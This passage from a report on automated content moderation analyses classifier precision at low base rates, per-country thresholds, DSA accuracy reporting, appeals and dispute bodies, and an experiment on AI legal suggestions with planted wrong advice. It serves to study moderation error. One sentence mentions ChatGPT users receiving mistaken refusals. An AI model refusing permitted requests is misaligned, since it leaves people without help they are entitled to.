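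A classifier that imitates moderators can also benefit from legally irrelevant information. In *Context-Aware Content Moderation for German Newspaper Comments*, Krejca, Kietreiber and colleagues (2025) predicted which comments moderators at the Austrian newspaper Der Standard had deleted. Some of their models received the share of the user's other comments that had stayed online. That share is a reasonable clue to what a moderator will do, but a user's past rule-breaking doesn't make a new comment defamatory.

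For The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024), legal experts examined deleted comments from France, Germany and Sweden and judged between 87.5% and 99.7% of them lawful, depending on the country and platform. In Germany the share was 99.7% on Facebook and 98.9% on YouTube. The comments came from 60 of the largest Facebook pages and YouTube channels, according to Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*. Leuzinger adds that the sample contained several thousand comments and that media organisations and politicians ran the pages.

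This is strong evidence that most deletions on those pages went beyond what the law required, but much weaker evidence that fear of the law caused them or that a classifier made a mistake. People running a page can delete spam, insults and irrelevant comments for their own reasons, and only a quarter of the pages and channels published their moderation practices, according to The Future of Free Speech's *An Assessment of Social Media Content Removal in France, Germany, and Sweden*.

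The study also can't provide a false positive rate, because that requires the number of lawful comments that stayed up. Suppose a page receives 10,000 comments, almost all lawful, and 100 are deleted, including 99 lawful ones. Then 99% of the deleted comments are lawful, but the false positive rate is only about 1%.

Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms under the Digital Services Act, makes the opposite complaint. It reported that platforms systematically fail to enforce their own hate speech policies (Davies, 2026, *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes*). Both findings can be true, since a platform may delete many lawful comments and also leave up many that break its own rules.

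### When unlawful content is rare

Llama Guard 3 had an overall recall of 0.931 and false positive rate of 0.040 on English chatbot answers. Suppose a classifier had the same rates when measured against a country's law, and 0.2% of 1,000,000 items were unlawful. It would correctly flag 1,862 of the 2,000 unlawful items and wrongly flag 39,920 of the 998,000 lawful ones. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be about 4.5%.

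In a country where 0.5% of items were unlawful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 10.5%. Precision would be higher there because a larger share of items would be unlawful, even though the classifier would be no better at telling lawful from unlawful content. A developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 4% to about 0.19% to make half the flags in the first country correct without reducing recall.

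Test sets with equal numbers of lawful and unlawful items overstate a classifier's precision when most real items are lawful. In Krejca and colleagues' newspaper data, moderators had deleted 62,320 comments and left 1,011,773 online. The researchers discarded most of the online comments to make the two groups equal, a common practice when training classifiers. If a classifier caught 80% of the deleted comments and wrongly flagged 20% of the others, its precision would be 80% on the balanced data and about 20% on the full data.

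### Setting a threshold for each country

The next table shows the effect of raising the threshold in the example of 1,000,000 items, 2,000 of them unlawful. The first row uses the rates above, and the other two use invented rates.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 93.1% | 4% | 1,862 | 39,920 | 138 | 4.5% |
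| 0.80 | 80% | 0.5% | 1,600 | 4,990 | 400 | 24% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.05% | 1,000 | 499 | 1,000 | 67% |

The right threshold depends on what happens after a flag and on what the law requires. A threshold of 0.50 might suit a search for intimate images posted without consent if staff can check nearly 42,000 flags. For automatic copyright blocking in the EU, even 0.95 would be hard to defend, since a third of the blocked uploads would be lawful. In the United States, platforms usually have no duty to remove defamatory posts, so there may be no reason to block such posts automatically at any threshold.

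If the score is a true probability, the threshold follows from the harm that each mistake does. Let p be the probability that an item is unlawful, m the harm of missing an unlawful item and w the harm of wrongly blocking a lawful one. Blocking does less expected harm when p × m is greater than (1 − p) × w, that is, when

p > w / (m + w)

The threshold is 0.2 if a miss is four times as harmful as a wrongful block, and 0.8 if the reverse is true. Two countries can have different thresholds for the same category because their laws treat these harms differently.

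Classifier scores are often not true probabilities, especially after training on balanced data. Suppose that 90% of the items scoring 0.9 in a balanced test set are unlawful, so the odds are nine to one. In a country where 0.2% of items are unlawful, multiplying those odds by 0.002/0.998 gives a probability of about 1.8%. In a country where 0.5% are unlawful, the probability is about 4.3%. A developer who put 0.9 into the formula above would block far too much in both countries.

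Errors also vary with language. Llama Guard 3's F1 was much lower in Thai than in French, so one threshold probably won't produce the same mistakes in Thailand and France. It is safest to set each country's threshold using a labelled sample from that country and to recheck it when the law or the content changes.

### "Accuracy" under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. The Act doesn't define accuracy. The share of correct decisions would be a poor measure here, because in the example above a program that flags nothing is right 99.8% of the time.

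Wei and colleagues argue that platforms should report precision and recall instead. They connect the two measures to the rights the Act must balance. Each false positive interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, and each false negative can leave discriminatory content online. A single figure such as F1 would not show whether a platform removes too much or too little.

Platforms also have to decide whether to judge a classifier's decisions against the law or against their own terms of service, and whether to test it on all visible content or only on what users have reported. Since platforms base nearly all their decisions on their terms, most published accuracy figures probably measure how well classifiers enforce those terms. A platform can therefore report high accuracy even if its terms prohibit a great deal of lawful speech.

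The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* standardised the format of platforms' transparency reports. Platforms had to start collecting data for them on 1 July 2025, and the first were due in early 2026. The largest platforms must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, which helps but doesn't separate countries that share a language. One figure for German can combine posts from Germany and Austria, whose defamation laws differ.

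Measuring recall takes a lot of labeling because somebody has to look for violations among the items that the classifier passed. Wei and colleagues calculate how many randomly chosen items a platform must label to estimate the share of passed items that are violations to within 20% of its true value. The platform needs about 9,500 labels if the share is 1%, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%. In the example, the classifier misses 138 violations among the roughly 958,000 items it passes, or 0.014%. For a long stream of content with that share, the same formula requires roughly 670,000 labels.

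Better sampling reduces the amount of labelling. Wei and colleagues used a second classifier to sort comments into groups by score, then had people label more comments from the groups where violations were harder to predict. On six Reddit forums, this cut the labels needed by 15% to 42%. A poor second classifier doesn't bias the result, because people still make the final judgement. But Wei and colleagues studied personal attacks, which ordinary annotators can recognise. They caution that measuring recall for illegal content is feasible only if somebody can turn the legal definition into instructions that a skilled person without legal training can follow.

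### Why a score is not a standard of proof

English civil courts decide disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, treating a fact as proved if the evidence in the case shows it is more likely true than not. A classifier score above 0.5 is not equivalent to meeting this standard, and a score of 0.99 is not equivalent to proof beyond reasonable doubt, because the score estimates how likely an item is to have a particular label from its resemblance to other items, not from evidence about what happened in that case.

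Suppose a classifier gives the post about Keller a defamation score of 0.95 because annotators labelled most similar accusations as defamatory. If the customer produces receipts showing that Keller kept the deposits, an English court would find the accusation true, but the score for the original text would still be 0.95.

A single score also combines elements that a court considers separately. If a claimant has to prove five independent elements and each is 80% likely, each one meets the civil standard, but the probability that all five are true is about 33%. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore allow the post even though the claimant would normally win. The score doesn't reflect the burden of proof either, so when neither Keller nor the customer has any evidence, no single threshold can match both American and English law.

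## Sending contested cases to people and correcting mistakes

Unlike a classifier, a human reviewer can ask Anna Keller's customer for receipts. Reviewers are slow and expensive, so a platform has to choose which items they see.

### Which items need a reviewer

The most obvious signals that a person should review a post are a score close to the threshold and disagreement between two runs of a model. These pick out text that is hard to read, but they can miss the post about Keller, whose score doesn't depend on whether the customer has proof. A platform therefore also needs triggers based on the law. A person should review a post if its record marks a legal element as "unknown" and the answer would change what the platform has to do in that country. For the post about Keller, a legal review could change the outcome in England but would make little difference in the United States.

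Other good triggers for human review are a copyright match that the uploader calls a parody, a reworded version of a claim that a court has prohibited, and conflicting signals about the reader's location. If the classifier passes an unlawful post that has none of these triggers, a reviewer will normally see it only when somebody complains.

The threshold largely determines how much time human review takes. In the earlier example of a million items, a threshold of 0.50 produced nearly 42,000 flags. At five minutes each, checking them would take about 3,480 hours a day, or 435 eight-hour shifts. Checking the roughly 1,500 flags at a threshold of 0.95 would take 16 shifts, but the classifier would miss half the unlawful items.

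### What the reviewer needs

A reviewer who sees only the post and its score has little more information than the classifier used. The case file should also include the country whose law applies, the right the complainant claims, the disputed passage, the current rule, and the evidence from both sides.

| Category | Evidence to request | Who can judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Which statement is false, and documents that support or disprove it | A lawyer who knows that country's law, or a court if the evidence conflicts |
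| Copyright | Ownership, territory, any licence, and the exception the uploader relies on | Trained staff for dates and licences, a lawyer for parody or pastiche |
| Privacy | The person's public role, the age of the information, and any consent or erasure request | A data protection specialist for that country |

Moderators need to know a country's law as well as its language. A moderator in Vienna can read a post from Munich without knowing German criminal law. Google's *EU DSA Report* says the company sends removal orders from courts and government agencies to teams that check whether the material may violate a law or a product policy.

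Reviewers also need to be able to answer "I can't tell". The platform can then apply a default it has already chosen, such as leaving up an unproven accusation but hiding an intimate image while it asks about consent.

### From notice to out-of-court settlement

Suppose Keller lives in Germany and reports the customer's post. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, her notice must explain why the post is illegal, link to it, identify her and state that she is acting in good faith. The platform must decide on the notice and tell her the result. If it withholds the post in Germany, Article 17 requires it to send the customer a statement of reasons. The statement must include the restriction and where it applies, the facts, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools, and how to object.

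The customer then has at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, and can attach the receipts. Software alone may not decide the complaint. The right to complain also covers rejected notices of illegal content, according to the European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, so Keller could have complained if the platform had rejected hers. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and settlement, but not from those on notices and reasons.

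Either side can also go to court or take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decision doesn't bind the platform. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) count eleven such bodies in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. All are currently free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees reward the bodies for handling many cases rather than for deciding them well.

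American copyright law has a much more mechanical procedure, in section 512 of the Copyright Act.

| Step | EU Digital Services Act | US copyright notice and counter-notice |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any illegal content; complaints also cover decisions under house rules | Copyright only |
| First decision | The platform assesses the claim | The platform removes the material if the notice is complete, to keep its protection from liability |
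| User's reply | A free complaint to the platform | A counter-notice, under penalty of perjury, with a name, an address and consent to a court's jurisdiction |
| Next step | An out-of-court body or a court | The platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues |

The American procedure is easier to automate because the platform mainly checks whether each form is complete. But the platform forwards the counter-notice to the claimant, so a critic who wants a video restored has to give a home address to the company that had it removed and risk a lawsuit. The European procedure is easier on users, but it relies on the platform to judge disputes like Keller's.

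Neither procedure fits chatbots well. In August 2026 the European Union added ChatGPT to its list of very large online search engines, which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risks. But the Act's rules on internal complaints and out-of-court settlement apply to online platforms, so they probably do not help a ChatGPT user who receives a mistaken refusal.

### Abuse of notices

People also use legal notices to remove accurate criticism. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, warns in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that people can use the Digital Services Act and the GDPR to pressure platforms into removing posts whose meaning depends heavily on context, which defamation claims often concern. Automattic resists demands it considers a threat to free expression and tells users about complaints unless the law forbids it.

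Under Article 23 of the Act, a platform must warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices and then temporarily stop processing their notices. In the United States, a claimant who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes copyright can be liable for damages. Both rules target blatant abuse, but a businessman who denies a true accusation will rarely look like a blatant abuser because the platform can't tell that he is lying.

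The number of notices should never raise a classifier's score. Five hundred identical complaints from a company's employees are no better evidence than one. A platform would do better to treat them as a single request for review and to record how often each sender's claims turn out to be right.

The Act also gives priority to notices from trusted flaggers, organisations that national regulators have approved for their expertise. They could save reviewers a lot of work, but funding appears to be a problem, judging by the title of a 2026 study of their role, *There is literally zero funding*.

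### Facebook's German form

A well-designed form can collect much of the information for the reviewer's file. Sekwenz and colleagues reproduce the form Facebook uses for legal complaints in Germany. The user first selects the country whose laws the content allegedly violates, then chooses between intellectual property, defamation, privacy or erasure under the GDPR, and another law. The last option opens a list of 22 entries from German law, plus "Something else". The list includes incitement to hatred (section 130 of the Criminal Code), insult (section 185) and disparaging the memory of a dead person (section 189).

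The platform can use the first two answers to work out which country's rule to look up and which specialist to involve. The long list is much harder for ordinary users. Keller could report the post under "Defamation", or choose the last option and find defamation again among the crimes. If the two routes lead to different teams, the same post could get different results. The form suggests that users may want advice from a qualified lawyer first, but few people will pay for that over one post. A form that asked Keller which sentence is false, and for evidence that it is false, would give the reviewer more useful information than a section number.

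### Testing AI help for people who report posts

Sekwenz and colleagues tested whether AI can help users choose the right provision. They built a copy of a social media reporting system and recruited people in Germany who spoke fluent English. The analysis covers 450 participants, 150 in each of three groups:

- One group had no AI assistance.
- Another saw a single provision, already highlighted, with a short reason for choosing it.
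- The remaining group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance.

Each participant looked through 12 posts, ten of them harmless. The other two were variants of one illegal case, which concerned banned symbols, incitement to crime, incitement to hatred or illegal drug sales. Two of the researchers checked the fictional scenarios, which ChatGPT had created from German court cases. Participants chose a provision, marked the legal elements and the evidence for them, and recommended an action.

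In the two groups with AI help, the advice was correct for one illegal post and deliberately wrong for the other. The wrong advice suggested a closely related provision, an overly broad one or an irrelevant one. For a post inciting hatred, for example, the AI might suggest incitement to crime, defamation of religion or a law on private images. Both groups got the same wrong provision for a given case. In the group that saw arguments on both sides, the stronger arguments supported the wrong provision.

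| Result | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median decision time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The difference of 28 percentage points under wrong advice is large and statistically clear. Closely related provisions misled people most, and irrelevant ones least. The small difference in accuracy under correct advice could be due to chance, but the researchers also could not show that the two designs were equally accurate. The evidence for the 32-second gap in speed is borderline, since one statistical test narrowly found a difference and another narrowly did not.

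If we take the percentages at face value, a single suggestion gives better results than arguments on both sides only if the AI is wrong less than about 14% of the time. At a 10% error rate, participants would be right 82.6% of the time with one suggestion and 81.2% with arguments on both sides. At a 30% error rate, the figures would be 74.5% and 79.6%. Arguments on both sides therefore look like the safer design for contested legal cases, where errors are common and often plausible.

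AI help didn't reliably improve the reasons people gave. Two trained raters scored the written explanations for their coverage of legal elements, proportionality, depth and overall quality, and the three groups didn't differ reliably on any of the four. These results don't support the warning in the paper's abstract that a single suggestion can make explanations worse than having no help. The unaided group scored slightly lower on all four measures, by amounts that could easily be chance.

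Choosing the right law also didn't make people more restrained. When the planted error was an overly broad provision, 91.7% of those who saw arguments on both sides recommended a severe step, such as removing the post or suspending the account, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. This difference was not statistically reliable either. A planned comparison of how people handled irrelevant suggestions was uninformative because almost everyone made the same choice.

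Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two groups with AI help, so the experiment doesn't show whether either design is better than no help. They also excluded people who reported harmless posts, so it doesn't show how often the AI would encourage mistaken reports. None of the cases involved defamation, copyright or privacy. The participants were ordinary users, and a lawyer reviewing a post might be harder to mislead. A platform could run the same experiment on its own reviewers before giving them AI suggestions.

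### How often dispute bodies overturn platforms

Between October 2025 and September 2026, the dispute body Appeals Centre Europe overturned 74% of the platform decisions for which it could review the content, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). The share was 59% between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, overturned an even larger share. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for a company that sells moderation software.

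| Decisions challenged | Share decided against the platform |
|---|---|
| 165 million internal appeals in the Act's first two years (European Commission) | 30% |
| Disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok closed by out-of-court bodies, first half of 2025 (European Commission) | 52% |
| User Rights, 2025, all concluded proceedings (Eder and colleagues) | 84.4% |
| User Rights, 2025, cases with a substantive legal review (Eder and colleagues) | 72.1% |
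| Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed content, to March 2026 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, reviewed content, to September 2026 | 74% |

None of these percentages is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because appealed cases are not a random sample. People appeal when they care about the result and think they can win. Many disputes also come from organisations that look for a particular kind of failure. In its report to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had reviewed over 2,100 decisions to leave content up, and three groups that campaign or work on hate speech had disputed more than 1,000 of them.

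The mix of subjects also affects the overall share. The centre began accepting disputes about fraud and scams in December 2025, and they soon became its largest category. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) reports that the centre found violations in 86% of the scam cases. Adding 1,000 cases with that rate to the 2,907 reviewed in the earlier period would raise the overall share from 59% to 66%, even if platforms moderated everything else as before.

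Platforms affect the sample too, because they choose which content to hand over. Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the centre requested in the latest period. When a platform sends nothing, the centre may decide in the user's favour by default, as it did in 7,378 of 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026. Platforms lost 88% of the time if those defaults are counted, but a default means only that the centre didn't receive the content.

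The centre's figures are also weak evidence about national law, because the centre judges whether platforms followed their own policies. Its report to March 2026 lists copyright and illegal content among the subjects it doesn't handle. It has since begun to accept disputes about fake Google Maps reviews, which are closer to defamation.

### Small countries and languages

If a platform receives 20 legal complaints a week in a small country and each takes half an hour, reviewing them takes ten hours. Keeping one reviewer on duty around the clock takes 168 paid hours a week, or just over four full-time employees, who would spend about 6% of their time on those complaints. A company will prefer to share reviewers between countries, or have an outside lawyer take the cases during office hours. Either arrangement is reasonable where the law sets no fixed deadline, but neither can meet a three-hour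 limit like India's.

Published staffing figures are of little use for judging local expertise. Trujillo and colleagues note that Meta reports all its Facebook and Instagram moderators as proficient in English, and that its moderators in languages such as Spanish and Portuguese also handle content from outside the EU. A count of Portuguese speakers therefore doesn't show how many know anything about Portuguese law.

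The Slovak association digiQ sent Appeals Centre Europe disputes about hate speech that platforms had left online, most of it in Slovak. The centre overturned 84% of the decisions it could review, compared with 70% for all hate speech that platforms had left up. According to the centre, the posts had escaped automated filters or had not been assessed. DigiQ chose which posts to send, so the gap doesn't prove that platforms moderate Slovak worse than other languages. A platform could check whether it does by having Slovak speakers review a random sample, which would cost far less than permanent night shifts.

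### Putting a reversal back into the system

Restoring one post corrects one mistake, but the reason for the reversal determines what else should change.

| Reason for the reversal | What to change | Where |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier mistook a denial for an accusation | The label and the training data | Every country |
| The customer proved the accusation against Keller | The recorded facts and the legal result for this post | Countries where proof changes the result, such as England and Germany |
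| The German rule left out an exception | The rule, and earlier decisions that relied on it | Germany |
| A random sample contains too many wrongful blocks | The threshold | One category in one country |
| The platform didn't send the content to the dispute body | Nothing in the classifier | Only the disputed post |

The case with the receipts is the easiest to get wrong, because if a developer adds the customer's post to the training data as "lawful" without the receipts, the classifier may learn that calling a travel agent a fraud is generally lawful. The developer can instead store the post with the receipts and add it to the paired test items. Default decisions, which are made because information is missing, should stay out of the training data altogether. At User Rights, they made up 66% of decisions in cases where platforms should have supplied restricted content.

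Appeals can still show that a system performs worse than the platform promised. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees, treats the number of successful appeals as the minimum number of wrongful removals. In its example, a platform reverses 47,000 of 1,000,000 removals, so its error rate is at least 4.7%, above the 3% maximum it promised. This conclusion holds unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were mistaken or made for reasons other than a wrongful removal. It doesn't matter who chose to appeal, because errors among the other removals could only raise the rate.

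The method counts only reversals based on the same evidence and rule as the original decision. If an uploader produces a licence on appeal, the original decision may have been reasonable at the time. For defamation and copyright, a platform therefore has to record whether each successful appeal included new evidence, or it will overcount its classifier's mistakes.

A low number of reversals doesn't show that a system works well, because a platform can reduce it by rejecting more appeals. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament, cites HateAid's finding that the success rate of internal complaints in its project fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. Better first decisions could explain this fall, but so could stricter handling of complaints. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require platforms to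 announce an accuracy target in advance. It also lets them define accuracy as the share of decisions not successfully appealed, in which case rejecting more appeals would improve the score.

To set a threshold, a platform needs a random sample of unappealed decisions as well as its appeals. In an invented example, a platform blocks 10,000 posts in one country, users appeal 200 of the decisions, and reviewers reverse 120. The 60% reversal rate applies only to the appealed decisions, and the 120 known mistakes are 1.2% of all blocks. If reviewers then check a random 400 of the 9,800 unappealed decisions and find 12 mistakes, or 3%, the platform can estimate that about 294 of the 9,800 were wrong. Adding the 120 reversals gives roughly 414 wrongful blocks, or 4.1% of the total, which the platform can use to decide whether its threshold for that country is too low.

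Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms use well-reasoned decisions from dispute bodies to refine their policies, adjust thresholds and train moderators. This depends on platforms accepting the decisions. According to User Rights, TikTok ultimately handled content in line with User Rights' recommendations in almost 90% of cases, while Meta's platforms did so in about 13%.

When a platform corrects a mistake, it also has to update its matching software. If it restores the customer's warning in Germany but leaves the text on its list of blocked claims, the filter will remove the warning again whenever somebody reposts it.
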